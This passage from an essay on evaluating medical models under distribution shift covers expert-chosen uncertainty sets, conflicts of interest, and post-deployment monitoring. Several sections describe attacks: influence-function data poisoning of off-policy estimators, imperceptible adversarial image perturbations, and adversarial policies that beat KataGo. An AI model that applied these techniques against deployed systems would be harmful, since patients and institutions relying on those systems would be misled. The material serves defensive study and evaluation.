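Suppose the second hospital will buy a model only if the bound on its error is at most 0.25. If the uncertainty set allows up to 60% old patients but no change in frailty, the bound is 0.22 and the hospital buys the model. If the set also allows the error among old patients to rise to 0.40, the bound is 0.28 and the hospital doesn't buy it. The developer therefore has an interest in leaving that risk out. A competitor has the opposite interest, and so does a cautious institution if people will blame it for harm done by a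 new model but not for the misdiagnoses that continue without one.

These interests can affect the set even if nobody lies. Douglas describes a study of dioxin that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of rat livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven pathologists could not agree on every slide, so they voted and called four votes out of seven a consensus. Their reading led Maine to relax its rules. The classification system had changed in the meantime, so the industry's request may not explain the lower estimate of risk. But expert judgement evidently left room for more than one answer, and the choice among them affected regulation.

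Blinding, which keeps experts from knowing how their answers affect the result, helps only partly. In the rat study, the pathologists could tell from visible liver damage which animals had received the higher doses, and most of the borderline cases were among those animals. A modeller can hide the bound from a clinician, but the clinician will still guess that frailer patients make a model look worse.

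An interested party can also choose its experts. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) argues that a party with enough resources and connections can nearly always find a credentialed expert to make a reasonable case for the reading it prefers. Suppose each clinician has a 30% chance of sincerely saying that only the ages will change. A developer who asks five of them independently has an 83% chance of hearing this from at least one, and can then quote only that clinician. The hospital can guard against this by choosing the panel itself and requiring all of the panel's answers to be public. It should also ask who pays the experts.

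### Which patients the chosen variables protect

The choice of variables may matter even more than the size of the set. In the warfarin experiment by Singh and colleagues, ROPE's set allowed for an increase in patients of unrecorded race, for whom the dosing policy did worse. An expert thinking about an ageing district would have named age instead.

Suppose, for example, that the policy gets the dose right for 70% of patients whose race is on record and 50% of those whose race is not, whatever their age. The unrecorded group makes up 10% of patients in training, so the average accuracy is 0.68. At a hospital where the group makes up 20%, the average is 0.66. If the expert names only age, and the unrecorded group is equally common at every age, the lower bound stays at 0.68 however wide the cap. If she names race with a cap of 2, the lower bound is 0.66, which holds at that hospital.

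Even the correct bound on the average falls by only two points, although half of the patients in question get the wrong dose. A board that wants to protect these patients needs to see the 50% figure as well as the bound.

Patients of unrecorded race are also unlikely to ask for that figure. No organisation represents them, and they may not know they belong to the group, which exists only because of how staff filled in a form. Someone has to look for such groups deliberately, starting with those for whom the model does worst.

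### Choosing who decides

Subject experts are the natural choice to estimate how likely a change is, though there are doubts about their calibration. But they have no better claim than anyone else to say how many more misdiagnoses among frail patients would be acceptable in exchange for fewer among young ones. They may also have a stake in the answer if the model would save them work or replace some of what they do.

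Developers often know the model's weaknesses best, because they can see its errors for each group. They should have to disclose those errors and calculate the bounds that others ask for. But they should not also choose the cut-off, because they gain most from a small uncertainty set.

A regulator can compare many hospitals and answers to the public. But a single cut-off for every hospital raises Jeffrey's problem of the child and the monkey. A set suitably strict for a hospital with a current error of 0.21 may stop one with an error of 0.35 from adopting a model that would help its patients. Regulators may also prefer large sets, for the same reason other cautious institutions do.

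The people affected bear the consequences, and they may know of changes that nobody else has considered, such as a clinic that has started turning people away. But their interests differ. At the second hospital, present practice misdiagnoses 21% of both young and old patients. The model would misdiagnose 10% of the young and 30% of the old, or 40% of the old if they are frailer. Old patients would do worse under the model even if nothing changed, which the average of 19% hides. A panel of mostly young patients might approve the model in good faith.

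The hospital board seems best placed to set the cut-off, because it knows the present error and what the model is for. A regulator could require every set to include a minimum range of changes, so that a board eager to save money could not shrink the set at will. Before choosing, the board should hear from patients in the groups that each set would leave out. It should also publish its reasons. Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgements. Here, the board would have to record that it left out frailer patients, how likely the experts thought such patients were to arrive, and why it considered that chance acceptable.

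## How an adversary can make the estimate wrong

A hospital board may leave frailer patients out of the uncertainty set because its experts think such patients are unlikely to arrive. But the experts have estimated how often these patients arrive when nobody is deliberately sending them. A competitor might want the model to fail, and a nearby clinic might save money by sending its frailest patients to the hospital.

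An adversary can cause a false approval or a false rejection. In a false approval, the true result is worse than the bound, so the hospital adopts an unsafe model or policy. In a false rejection, the estimate is worse than the true result, so the hospital turns down a good model or policy. A larger uncertainty set protects against false approval but makes false rejection more likely, so it matters which one the adversary wants.

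He can interfere in three places.

| Where he interferes | To cause a false approval | To cause a false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation data | Hide misdiagnoses at the first hospital | Add misdiagnoses that never happened |
| Deployment environment | Send frailer patients to the second hospital | Usually impossible, because the estimate comes before deployment |
| Choice of set | Persuade the experts to leave out frailty | Persuade them to include absurd hospitals |

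Interfering with the choice of uncertainty set takes no technical skill, and people with a conflict of interest may do it without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Altering the evaluation data

Suppose the first hospital evaluates its model on 1,000 patients. The model misdiagnoses 70 of the 700 young patients and 90 of the 300 old ones. An adversary who can edit 5% of the records marks 50 of the misdiagnosed old patients as correctly diagnosed. The measured average error falls from 0.16 to 0.11, and the age-only bound with a cap of 2 falls twice as far, from 0.22 to 0.12. If 45% of the second hospital's patients are old, the true error there is 0.19, well above the altered bound.

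The bound moves twice as far as the average because the worst case doubles the share of old patients, which doubles the effect of each altered record. In general, with a cap of c, changing the outcomes in a share ε of the records can move the bound by up to c × ε. A robust evaluation can therefore be more sensitive to tampering than an ordinary one.

Off-policy evaluation multiplies the effect again. In the earlier ROPE example with 200 patients, each treated patient counts twice. Suppose someone alters the records of ten past patients who took the drug and recovered to show that they did not recover. The worst-case value of the new treatment rule falls from 0.78 to 0.58. Present practice cures 75%, so the ten false entries make the hospital reject a rule it would otherwise have accepted.

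Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Data poisoning attacks on off-policy policy evaluation methods*, studied how much damage a skilled attacker could do by altering the data. (Singh is also the lead author of the ROPE paper.) Their attacker knows the data, the policy under evaluation and the estimation method, and can alter a limited share of the records, each by a limited amount.

Trying every possible combination of records would take far too long, so he uses influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. The influence of a record is the rate at which the final estimate changes as that record changes slightly. It includes the indirect effect of the record on any model that the estimator fits to the data. For small changes, the effects roughly add up:

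change in the estimate ≈ Σ Iᵢ · δᵢ

Here Iᵢ is the influence of record i and δᵢ is the attacker's change to that record. The attacker picks the records with the greatest influence and moves each one in the direction that shifts the estimate most.

Lobo and colleagues attacked five estimators:

- Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) learns a value for every state and action that agrees with the reward plus the value of the next state.
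- Weighted importance sampling (WIS) reweights each patient's whole history and divides by the total weight.
- Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) reweights each reward separately and does not divide by the total weight.
- Consistent per-decision importance sampling (CPDIS) does the same as PDIS but does divide by the total weight.
- The weighted doubly robust estimator (WDR) combines learned values with weights.

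The experiments used five simulators, two of them medical. One models chemotherapy for a growing tumour and the other models four kinds of treatment for HIV. In the HIV simulator, the attack altered 5% of the records, about 2,500 of 50,000, to push the estimate down and cause a false rejection. The BRM estimate changed by 334%, which would make a policy worth 100 seem to be worth −234. The WDR estimate changed by 118%, but PDIS changed by only 1.6%, CPDIS by 0.2% and WIS by less than 0.01%.

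The results for all the simulators give a less tidy ranking. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the percentage error.

| Estimator | Cancer | HIV | Gridworld | Cartpole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRM | 0.9–1.0 | 343–441 | 95–98 | 0 | 0.1 |
| WDR | 3.4–3.7 | 140–893 | 26–27 | 0 | 0 |
| PDIS | 9–11 | 1.4–2.4 | 97–98 | over 4 billion | 98–100 |
| CPDIS | 0.5–0.6 | 0.1–0.2 | 0 | 0 | 47–99 |
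| WIS | 0.7 | 0–0.1 | 0 | 0–0.1 | 100 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many records these attacks altered. The caption gives the share as 1.0, which would normally mean all of them, but the introduction attributes errors of this size in HIV and Mountain Car to altering 3–5% of records. The smaller share seems more likely because the HIV figures are close to those from the separate 5% experiment.

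Lobo and colleagues suggest that WIS and CPDIS usually withstood attack because dividing by the total weight limits how much any single record can affect the estimate. The weight of a patient's history is the product of the weights for each decision in it. The researchers kept the estimated probability of each recorded action at or above 0.01, which limits the weight for one decision to 100, but two decisions at that limit still produce a weight of 10,000. Without the division, a few patients can dominate the estimate.

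WIS and CPDIS both failed in Mountain Car, where BRM and WDR hardly changed, so neither is safe everywhere. In every simulator, at least one estimator changed by less than 1%, so a hospital that runs several might notice an attack when their estimates disagree. However, each attack targeted only one estimator, and an attacker who expected this comparison could try to change all the estimates together.

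Random changes of the same size caused no significant error, so a hospital that knows its estimate can withstand ordinary clerical mistakes has learned little about whether it can withstand deliberate changes. Standard software for finding unusual records did not help much. In the HIV simulator with WDR, one detector flagged 47% of the altered records but also 16% of the untouched ones. With 5% of records altered, about one in eight of the records it flagged had been altered. Another detector flagged 8% of the altered records and 7% of the others.

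However, the attack could move a record by up to half the typical distance between two records, and the version in the table puts the whole change into a single measurement. A clinician who looked at the record might well notice such a jump in one laboratory value. The attacker also knew far more than most outsiders would, although Lobo and colleagues point out that health researchers often publish their data and models so that others can check them.

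### Certified defences

Because the attack relies on an approximation, it gives only a lower bound on the damage an adversary could do. An estimator that survived it might still fail under a better attack. A certified defence has a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first such certificates for policies learned from recorded data. The method divides the patients' records into many parts, trains a policy on each part, and lets the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing one patient's record affects only one part, so K such changes can alter at most K votes. If the leading action is more than 2K votes ahead, the decision cannot change. For example, if 60 of 100 policies vote for drug A and 30 for drug B, the lead of 30 votes protects against up to 14 changes. Replacing a record counts as two changes, a removal and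 an addition, so the same lead protects against up to seven replacements.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended certificates to settings where chance affects what happens next and where actions can be continuous, such as doses. They add random noise during training so that no small group of records can affect the result much, a technique from privacy research called differential privacy. If total rewards lie between 0 and b, their guarantee for the expected value is

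value after the attack ≥ e^(−ε) × (value without the attack − bδ)

Here ε and δ describe how much altering the permitted number of records can change the result of the randomised training. The paper reports that performance falls by at most 50% when an attacker alters up to 7% of the training data, whereas the earlier method guaranteed this only up to 0.008%.

A guarantee of half the original performance may be too weak to use. A treatment rule that cures 84% of patients would have a guaranteed cure rate of only 42%, below the 75% that the hospital already achieves. These certificates also apply to learning a policy, not to estimating its value. The formula requires the policy's value without the attack, which a hospital does not know if its only records may be poisoned. The same mathematics could in principle protect an estimate, because it applies to any bounded result of a suitably randomised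 calculation.

Both defences start by limiting how many records an attacker can change. Within that limit, he can write anything he likes, however implausible.

### People who respond to the model

Once a model is deployed, the adversary may be someone with an ordinary interest in its decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their home, which correlates with success at school. Parents who know this can buy an attic full of unread books.

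Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game in which the school publishes its rule and each family then decides whether to change its inputs. Acceptance is worth +1 to the family and rejection −1, so a family will change its inputs only if the change costs less than 2. These costs determine which distributions the school might face.

Suppose a book costs 0.02. Then no family will buy 100 or more. If the school wants to admit families that really own more than 100 books, it can set the threshold at 200, because only those families will find it worthwhile to reach it. This works as long as those families buy whatever books they need to reach the threshold. A family with 150 books that refuses to buy unread ones would be wrongly rejected.

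Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that spammers could easily add words but would lose money by removing links or telephone numbers. Their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. However, the researchers simulated the spammers' responses and call their own cost figures "rather arbitrary".

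Finding the best rule can be very hard. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, even approximating the best accuracy closely is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no fast method can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small adjustment would improve, unless two classes of problems that computer scientists believe are different are the same. Evaluating an existing model is easier, because the modeller only has to work out how each person would respond to a fixed rule. The second hospital has only this easier task, provided it knows people's costs and what they stand to gain.

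Medical billing shows how strong such incentives can be. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) puts medical fraud at $250 billion. Some of it is upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one provided. Other practices involve no false statement. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors on its website not to use the code for metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay. It recommended coding the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure, instead.

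A diagnostic model trained on the metabolic syndrome code would lose that input wherever doctors followed the advice. The patients would be no sicker, every remaining code would be true, and nobody would have meant to attack the model. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found the most advanced adversarial attacks in health care, but that this everyday behaviour suggested the motives for them already existed.

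### Why plausibility is a poor guide

Experts can reasonably reject unrealistic distributions when changes come from an ageing population or a new scanner, because such sources rarely produce implausible changes. But an adversary who knows the set will choose a distribution outside it, and may prefer one that experts have dismissed, because nobody will be looking for it.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built models that detect eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer from images, and successfully attacked all three. One model was more than 99% confident that a mole was benign. After they added a calculated pattern to the image, too faint for people to see, the model was 100% confident that the mole was malignant. Such a pattern has almost no chance of arising by accident. A clinician asked about likely changes in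 image quality would never mention it, and an uncertainty set built from years of ordinary images would not contain it, but an attacker can produce it at any time.

A defender can add each new attack to the set after seeing it. Researchers have tried this with Go, a board game at which the best programs are far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacking program got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then captured the ring. The attack worked even when KataGo used up to ten million search steps before each move, and one of the researchers learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

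Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested several defences by training new attackers against each one. KataGo's developers had already added hand-made examples of the ring attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the attacker.

| Defence | New attack | Games won by the attacker | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
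|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples | Variant of the ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Hand-made examples | A different trick, based on giving away two stones | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of training | Variant of the ring attack | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Another variant of the ring attack | 81% | under 5% |

The program trained on hand-made examples never lost to the original attacker, so a test against known attacks would have shown complete success. A third defence, using a different type of neural network, did not stop ring attacks either.

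The defences gave some protection, since the attacker that won 90% of games after the nine rounds won only 42% when the program searched much longer before each move. But Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be an easy case for defence, because the rules limit an attacker to a small number of legal moves. Human players see little difference between the variants and can defend against all of them.

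The original attacker played badly by normal standards, so an expert choosing which opponents to prepare for would probably have left it out. The comparison with hospitals has limits, because a Go attacker can practise against a copy of the program without limit, while a hospital's adversary may get only a few attempts unless the developer sells the model to anyone who wants it.

### A set built from what an attacker can do

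The modeller can instead ask how many cases an adversary could alter, and allow any change to those cases. This applies the approach of the certified defences to the patients that the second hospital will see.

Suppose an adversary can alter at most 5% of the hospital's cases, perhaps by swapping one patient for another, changing a laboratory value or tampering with an image. At worst, the prediction for every altered case changes from right to wrong, so the error rises by at most 0.05. The age-only bound with a cap of 2 was 0.22, so the new bound is 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27.

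An adversary who can add cases but not alter existing ones does slightly less harm. If the added cases make up 5% of the total and the model gets them all wrong, the worst error is 0.95 × 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.259.

The bound of 0.27 holds for the hospital where the age-only set failed. The extra misdiagnoses among its old patients are equivalent to altering 0.45 × 0.10 = 4.5% of all cases, and its total error is 0.235. The new bound is also below the joint bound of 0.32, so the hospital is protected against deliberate changes with a less pessimistic estimate than the joint set gives. Unlike either earlier set, the new one can contain kinds of patients that never appeared in the training data.

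The extra protection is only as good as the 5%.

| Share of cases that the adversary can alter | Bound |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.22 |
| 3% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.42 |

If the adversary can in fact alter 10% of cases, the error can reach 0.32, which exceeds the bound of 0.27. A hospital that can tolerate an error of 0.25 needs to know only whether anyone could alter more than 3% of cases, which is probably easier to determine than the exact share.

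Accidental changes use up the same allowance of 5 percentage points as attacks. At the hospital with the error of 0.235, frailer patients already account for 4.5 of those points. An adversary who altered another 5% of cases could raise the error to 0.285, above the bound. If the board expects both hidden frailty and an attack, it has to allow for each separately. The bound also holds only if at most 60% of patients are old. If 75% are old, the error is 0.25 before any attack, and an attack could raise it to 0.30.

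The 5% applies to cases at the second hospital, and the calculation assumes that the first hospital's records have not been altered. If someone changed the outcomes in 5% of those records too, the true age-only bound could be 0.32 when the hospital calculates 0.22. Adding 0.05 for changes after deployment would raise the true bound to 0.37. The same false entries could also make the hospital calculate a joint bound of 0.32 when the true one is 0.42.

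A clinician has no special knowledge of how many cases an adversary could reach. She may know that a nearby clinic refers 3% of the hospital's patients, but not that an outside company enters the billing codes for another 30%. If both could act against the hospital, the limit is 33% and the bound is 0.55. Someone who knows the computer systems has to find out who can edit records, whether staff share passwords, and whether one software update could change every record at once. When a billing department adopts a new coding rule, the change is not limited to 5% of patients.

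Security measures can lower the limit. Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image or test result when a hospital first records it, so investigators can later tell whether anyone has changed the stored file. This would not reveal that someone had held the camera at a misleading angle or sent unusual patients.

Clinical knowledge is still needed to judge what an alteration would do. A security specialist may find that a contractor can change patients' recorded occupations but not their laboratory results. A clinician and the developer can then work out whether a false occupation could ever change a diagnosis. If not, those records need not count towards the 5%. The clinician can also say which changes a doctor would notice before acting on the model's answer.

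Even a correct limit protects only the average error across all patients. If 5% of the hospital's patients come from one clinic, an adversary could make the model misdiagnose all of them without pushing the total error above 0.27. The hospital would need a separate limit for that clinic's patients, based on who handles their referrals and records.

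## Testing a set before and after deployment

The hospital's bound of 0.27 assumes that at most 60% of patients are old, that the model misdiagnoses at most 30% of old patients and 10% of young ones, and that an adversary can alter at most 5% of cases. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and no single test would catch every mistake, so the hospital needs a sequence of tests that each check a different assumption.

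| Step | Claim that it can refute | What remains open if the set passes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts inspect the worst-case distribution | The set contains only plausible hospitals | Whether it leaves out plausible ones |
| The modeller checks past hospitals that he kept aside | The set covers the conditions met so far | Whether the next hospital is like the past ones |
| The modeller tests the assumed invariances | The error within each group is the same at existing sites | Whether it will be the same at the next site |
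| Outsiders search for damaging changes | No serious change lies outside the set | Changes that nobody thought of |
| The hospital monitors results in use | Present conditions lie within the set | Harm done before the monitoring reveals it |

### Inspecting the worst case

Before showing anyone the worst-case distribution, the modeller should check that it is the worst. In an experiment with pictures of faces, Thams and colleagues drew 400 random shifts of the same size as one their search had found, and none of them lowered the classifier's accuracy as much. If one had lowered it more, the search would have missed a worse case and the reported bound would have been too optimistic.

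The experts then judge whether such a hospital could exist. If they find it absurd, the set is too wide. But they see only distributions that the set contains, so this step can't show that the set is too narrow. The worst case in the age-only set is a hospital with 60% old patients and the usual error rates. A clinician may rightly call that plausible and never be asked about frailty. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case loss can give false confidence if the specified shifts miss important real changes.

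Experts can also compare the model with its alternative under the same conditions. Subbaswamy and colleagues calculated the accuracy of qSOFA, a simple score that doctors use to spot deteriorating patients, on the subsamples where their sepsis model did worst. The model was significantly more accurate at every subsample size. This comparison is useful because a model's poor performance in a hospital is not a reason to keep the old method if that method also does badly there. However, because sepsis is rare, a model can be accurate and still miss most cases, so a hospital would also want to compare how many true cases each method misses.

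### How small a change would reverse the decision

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, start from a finding and look for the smallest change that would overturn it, so nobody has to choose the size of a set first. Their stability value is

s = exp(−D)

where D is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution at which the finding no longer holds. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. A value of 0 means that no shift of the permitted kind can do it. The modeller can allow any change, or only a subcovariate shift in one variable.

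Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate the measure with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same fitted straight line and the same p-value of 0.002. The stability values of the slope are 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0. Changing the mix of cases could reduce the slope to zero in the first two datasets but not in the last two, a difference that an ordinary significance test can't detect.

The model's error is below the highest error the hospital will tolerate. The last column assumes that the hospital records frailty.

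| Highest tolerable error | Any change | Only the ages change | Only the share of frail patients changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 0.35 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.56 |

When any change is allowed, the values are always high because the smallest damaging shift makes misdiagnosed patients more common, so the other columns are more informative. For a hospital that tolerates an error of 0.30, ageing alone poses little risk, since every patient would have to be old before the error reached that limit. The error would also reach the limit if the share of frail patients rose from 15% to 50%, which is a smaller shift.

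Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, but say the threshold should depend on how much change one expects. They expect people to use the values mainly to rank findings by stability. The same comparison can also rank variables. Frailty ranks above age in every row, so the hospital should start recording frailty. However, the calculation cannot rank a variable that nobody has measured or show how likely any of these shifts is.

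### Checking the set on past hospitals

A modeller with records from past hospitals can build the set using some of them and check whether it contains the rest. Suppose the modeller holds out 11 hospitals and all of them fall inside the set. If the set misses a share m of hospitals in the long run, the chance of this result is (1 − m)¹¹. That chance stays above 5% until m reaches 24%, so a perfect result on 11 hospitals is still compatible with a miss rate just below that.

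| Past hospitals checked, all inside the set | Highest miss rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If one of the 11 hospitals falls outside the set, the limit rises to 36%. The modeller may then widen the set to include that hospital, but he can't count it as a success. He needs new hospitals to test the wider set.

The calculation also goes wrong if the modeller builds the set from the same hospitals he uses to check it. Suppose the share of old patients at 12 hospitals runs from 22% to 48%. If he uses that range as his limits, all 12 hospitals fall inside by construction. If he leaves out one hospital at a time and sets the range from the other 11, the hospitals with the highest and lowest shares each fall outside when left out. That gives a miss rate of 2 in 12, or 17%, which is close to the true chance of 2 in 13,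 or about 15%, that another hospital from the same pool would fall outside the full range.

The modeller should check whether each hospital lies in the set, as well as whether its error is below the bound. At a hospital with 35% old patients and an error of 0.40 among them, the total error is 0.205, which is below the age-only bound of 0.22 only because the hospital has fewer old patients than the set allows. If old patients were just as frail at a hospital with the largest share the set allows, the total error would exceed the bound. Small samples make it harder to tell whether a hospital lies in the set. If a hospital has verified diagnoses for only 100 old patients and the true error is 0.30, the measured rate will exceed 0.35 about one time in nine. The modeller therefore has to allow for sampling error before concluding that a hospital lies outside the set.

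He can use the same records to test the invariance assumptions. If the error within an age group is clearly different at even one hospital, that is enough to refute them.

The percentages in the table are based on the assumption that the next hospital is like a random draw from the same pool as the past ones. Holding out the most recent hospitals or years makes the test more realistic if conditions are changing gradually, but it does not help against an adversary. A set with a perfect record at 59 hospitals could fail at the next one if a clinic there decides to send away its frailest patients.

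### When the set is slightly too small

These tests leave much room for error, so it matters whether a guarantee weakens gradually or fails abruptly when the true shift is slightly larger than the set allows.

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) give a method whose guarantee weakens gradually, for models that return a list of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose a diagnostic model scores how badly each diagnosis fits the patient and lists those that score below a threshold. To make the list contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, the standard method picks the threshold that achieves this on a validation sample. That works only if future patients come from the same distribution as the sample. In a test on nine datasets with a 95% target, Cauchois and colleagues found that the standard method often fell short even when they changed the mix of inputs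 only slightly.

Their method chooses a stricter target so that the lists still work for every distribution in a divergence ball. If the lists contain the right answer for a share β of the validation patients, then under a shift of chi-squared radius ρ they contain it for at least

β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

If the share of old patients rises from 30% to 45% and nothing else changes, the radius of the shift is 0.054. To guarantee 90% at that radius, the lists must work for about 96% of the validation patients. If 60% of patients turn out to be old, the radius is 0.214, about four times what the modeller planned for, but the guarantee falls only to 84%. The ball also covers changes of the same size in other variables, so nobody has to specify age as the variable that will change.

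The modeller still has to choose the radius. Cauchois and colleagues search the validation data for the sizeable groups of patients for whom the lists work worst, and make the radius large enough to reach the target for those groups. They reason that future data may well differ from the current sample as much as parts of the sample differ from one another. They call this well motivated but "still heuristic". A single hospital's records may also contain no group that resembles the next hospital's patients.

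Other robust methods have no such margin. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) considers tests that decide which of two distributions produced the data when an adversary has contaminated some of it. The paper constructs cases in which a test designed for one level of contamination fails completely when the true level is higher by an amount that becomes negligible relative to the level itself. The hospital's allowance for attacks is safer in this respect, because if the adversary can alter 6% of cases instead of 5%, the error can exceed the bound by at most 0.01. But if the hospital also uses a statistical test to decide whether to keep the model, it should check how that test behaves when the 5% figure is slightly wrong.

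### Searching outside the set

If the experts who drew the set also validate it, they bring the same knowledge and gaps to both tasks. A clinician who didn't think of referrals when she drew the set is unlikely to think of them when she reviews it. She can catch slips, such as a limit the modeller copied wrongly, but her approval adds little evidence that the set is complete.

A second expert helps only if she would miss different things. Suppose any one clinician has a 40% chance of overlooking a particular change. If clinicians overlook it independently, the chance that all of them do is 16% for two clinicians and about 6% for three. But if half of that 40% comes from a blind spot that the whole specialty shares, the chance is 25% for two and 21% for three, and it never falls below 20% however many clinicians the hospital asks. The hospital then gains more from asking one billing clerk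 or nurse from the referring clinic than from asking ten more clinicians in the same specialty.

The searchers are looking for a change outside the set that someone could cause or that is reasonably likely to happen, and that is bad enough to alter the hospital's decision. They should list possible changes themselves before they see the set, because reading someone else's list tends to limit what a person considers. They also need access to the model to measure how much damage each change would do. Replaying old failures is not enough, since the Go program that never lost to its original attacker lost about nine games in ten to new attackers.

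Software can help with the search if the searchers have a causal model. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) combines a decision rule with a causal graph to calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits on the worst failure rate over a chosen set of changes. These changes can alter how strongly one variable affects another, and can add or remove arrows in the graph. In one example, an insurer offers lower premiums to drivers who have taken a driving class. Risky drivers then start taking the class, which changes the relation between taking it and being careful. Searchers could use the method to let a mechanism vary that the uncertainty set holds fixed. However, the limits are only guaranteed for the causal model the searchers supply, so the search can't cover a trait missing from the graph.

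The hospital can use two independent teams to estimate roughly how many damaging changes both have missed. Suppose one team finds eight changes, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's eight changes. If it also found half of all the damaging changes that exist, there are about 12. The teams have found ten between them, so about two are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a later catch. The estimate will be too low if some changes are hard for everyone to think of, which is likely. Even so, two lists with almost nothing in common clearly suggest that the search is far from complete.

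Independence also depends on who can suppress a bad result. If the developer hires the searchers and owns their report, the hospital may never learn about the changes that matter most. The hospital or a regulator should commission the search and receive every finding, along with a record of each revision to the set and the reason for it.

### Monitoring results in use

Once the second hospital uses the model, it can compare the results with what the set allows. The number of verified diagnoses it needs depends on which claim it tests. The figures below are for a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting the true value shown.

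| Claim | True value | Verified diagnoses needed |
|---|---|---|
| The total error is still 0.16 | 0.235 | About 230 |
| The total error is at most 0.22, the age-only bound | 0.235 | About 6,700 |
| The error among old patients is at most 0.30 | 0.40 | About 190, all of old patients |
| The error among young patients is at most 0.10 | 0.15 | About 360, all of young patients |

If the hospital verifies 20 diagnoses a week, it can detect within about 12 weeks that the error has risen from 0.16, but it needs more than six years to show that the bound has failed. If it used the model on 6,700 patients while it waited for proof, there would be about 170 more misdiagnoses than under present practice, which has a misdiagnosis rate of 21%.

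The quicker test of total error can instead raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the set. For example, a hospital with 45% old patients and no extra frailty has an error of 0.19, which the set allows, but a test with 230 cases would detect a rise from 0.16 more than a third of the time.

Monitoring the assumptions behind the bound works better. The hospital can measure the share of old patients every week, because this requires no verified diagnoses. Testing the error among old patients takes about ten weeks at 20 verified diagnoses a week, and a failed test refutes the claim on which the age-only bound depends.

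The hospital can turn this into a trigger. For example, it might verify the diagnoses of 200 old patients and withdraw the model if 71 or more were wrong. This would happen about 5% of the time if the true error rate among them is 0.30, and about 91% of the time if it is 0.40. A rate of 71 in 200 would also put the total error at about 0.215, just above present practice, so the model would no longer be worth using at this hospital. A hospital whose doctors misdiagnose 35% of patients should choose a higher trigger, because the model may still be better than its present practice even when the assumption is broken and the guarantee no longer holds.

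Before deployment, the board should write down what would trigger the model's withdrawal, who has the power to act on that trigger, and what must happen before the model can return. It should do this early because, after deployment, the people who bought the model will have reasons to explain bad results away.

The verified cases must also be a random sample. Doctors tend to recheck diagnoses that surprise them, and may never discover that an unsurprising one was wrong. The hospital can collect its first 200 cases in a silent trial, in which doctors don't see the model's predictions, so its errors don't affect any patient's care. The hospital has to keep testing after the trial, and repeated tests make false alarms more likely. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing has changed. Using a stricter level for each test, or a method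 designed for repeated testing, lowers that chance but makes real changes slower to detect.

### What monitoring would miss

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a measure called the detection error probability to decide how large a set of models to guard against. Take a reference model and a rival, and suppose someone has to guess from a fixed amount of data which of them produced it, using whichever makes the data more likely. The detection error probability is the average of the two chances of guessing wrong:

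½ × P(choose the rival when the reference is true) + ½ × P(choose the reference when the rival is true)

*Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) explains that a detection error probability of 0.5 means the models can't be told apart, and a value near 0 means they are easy to distinguish. The paper counts a rival model as worth guarding against if this probability is at least 0.2. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) uses the same idea to set the size of a whole neighbourhood of models. It chooses that size independently of any particular decision, whereas Hansen and Sargent base theirs on the worst case for the decision at hand.

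Suppose the reference is an error of 0.30 among old patients. With a threshold of 0.2, the set includes errors up to about 0.41 if there are 50 verified cases, but only up to about 0.32 if there are 2,000. The set shrinks as the records grow, like the sets based on goodness-of-fit tests. That makes less sense for a modeller worried about using the model at a different hospital than for an economist worried that a model of one country's economy was wrong all along, because in the economist's case a large error would have shown up in a long record.

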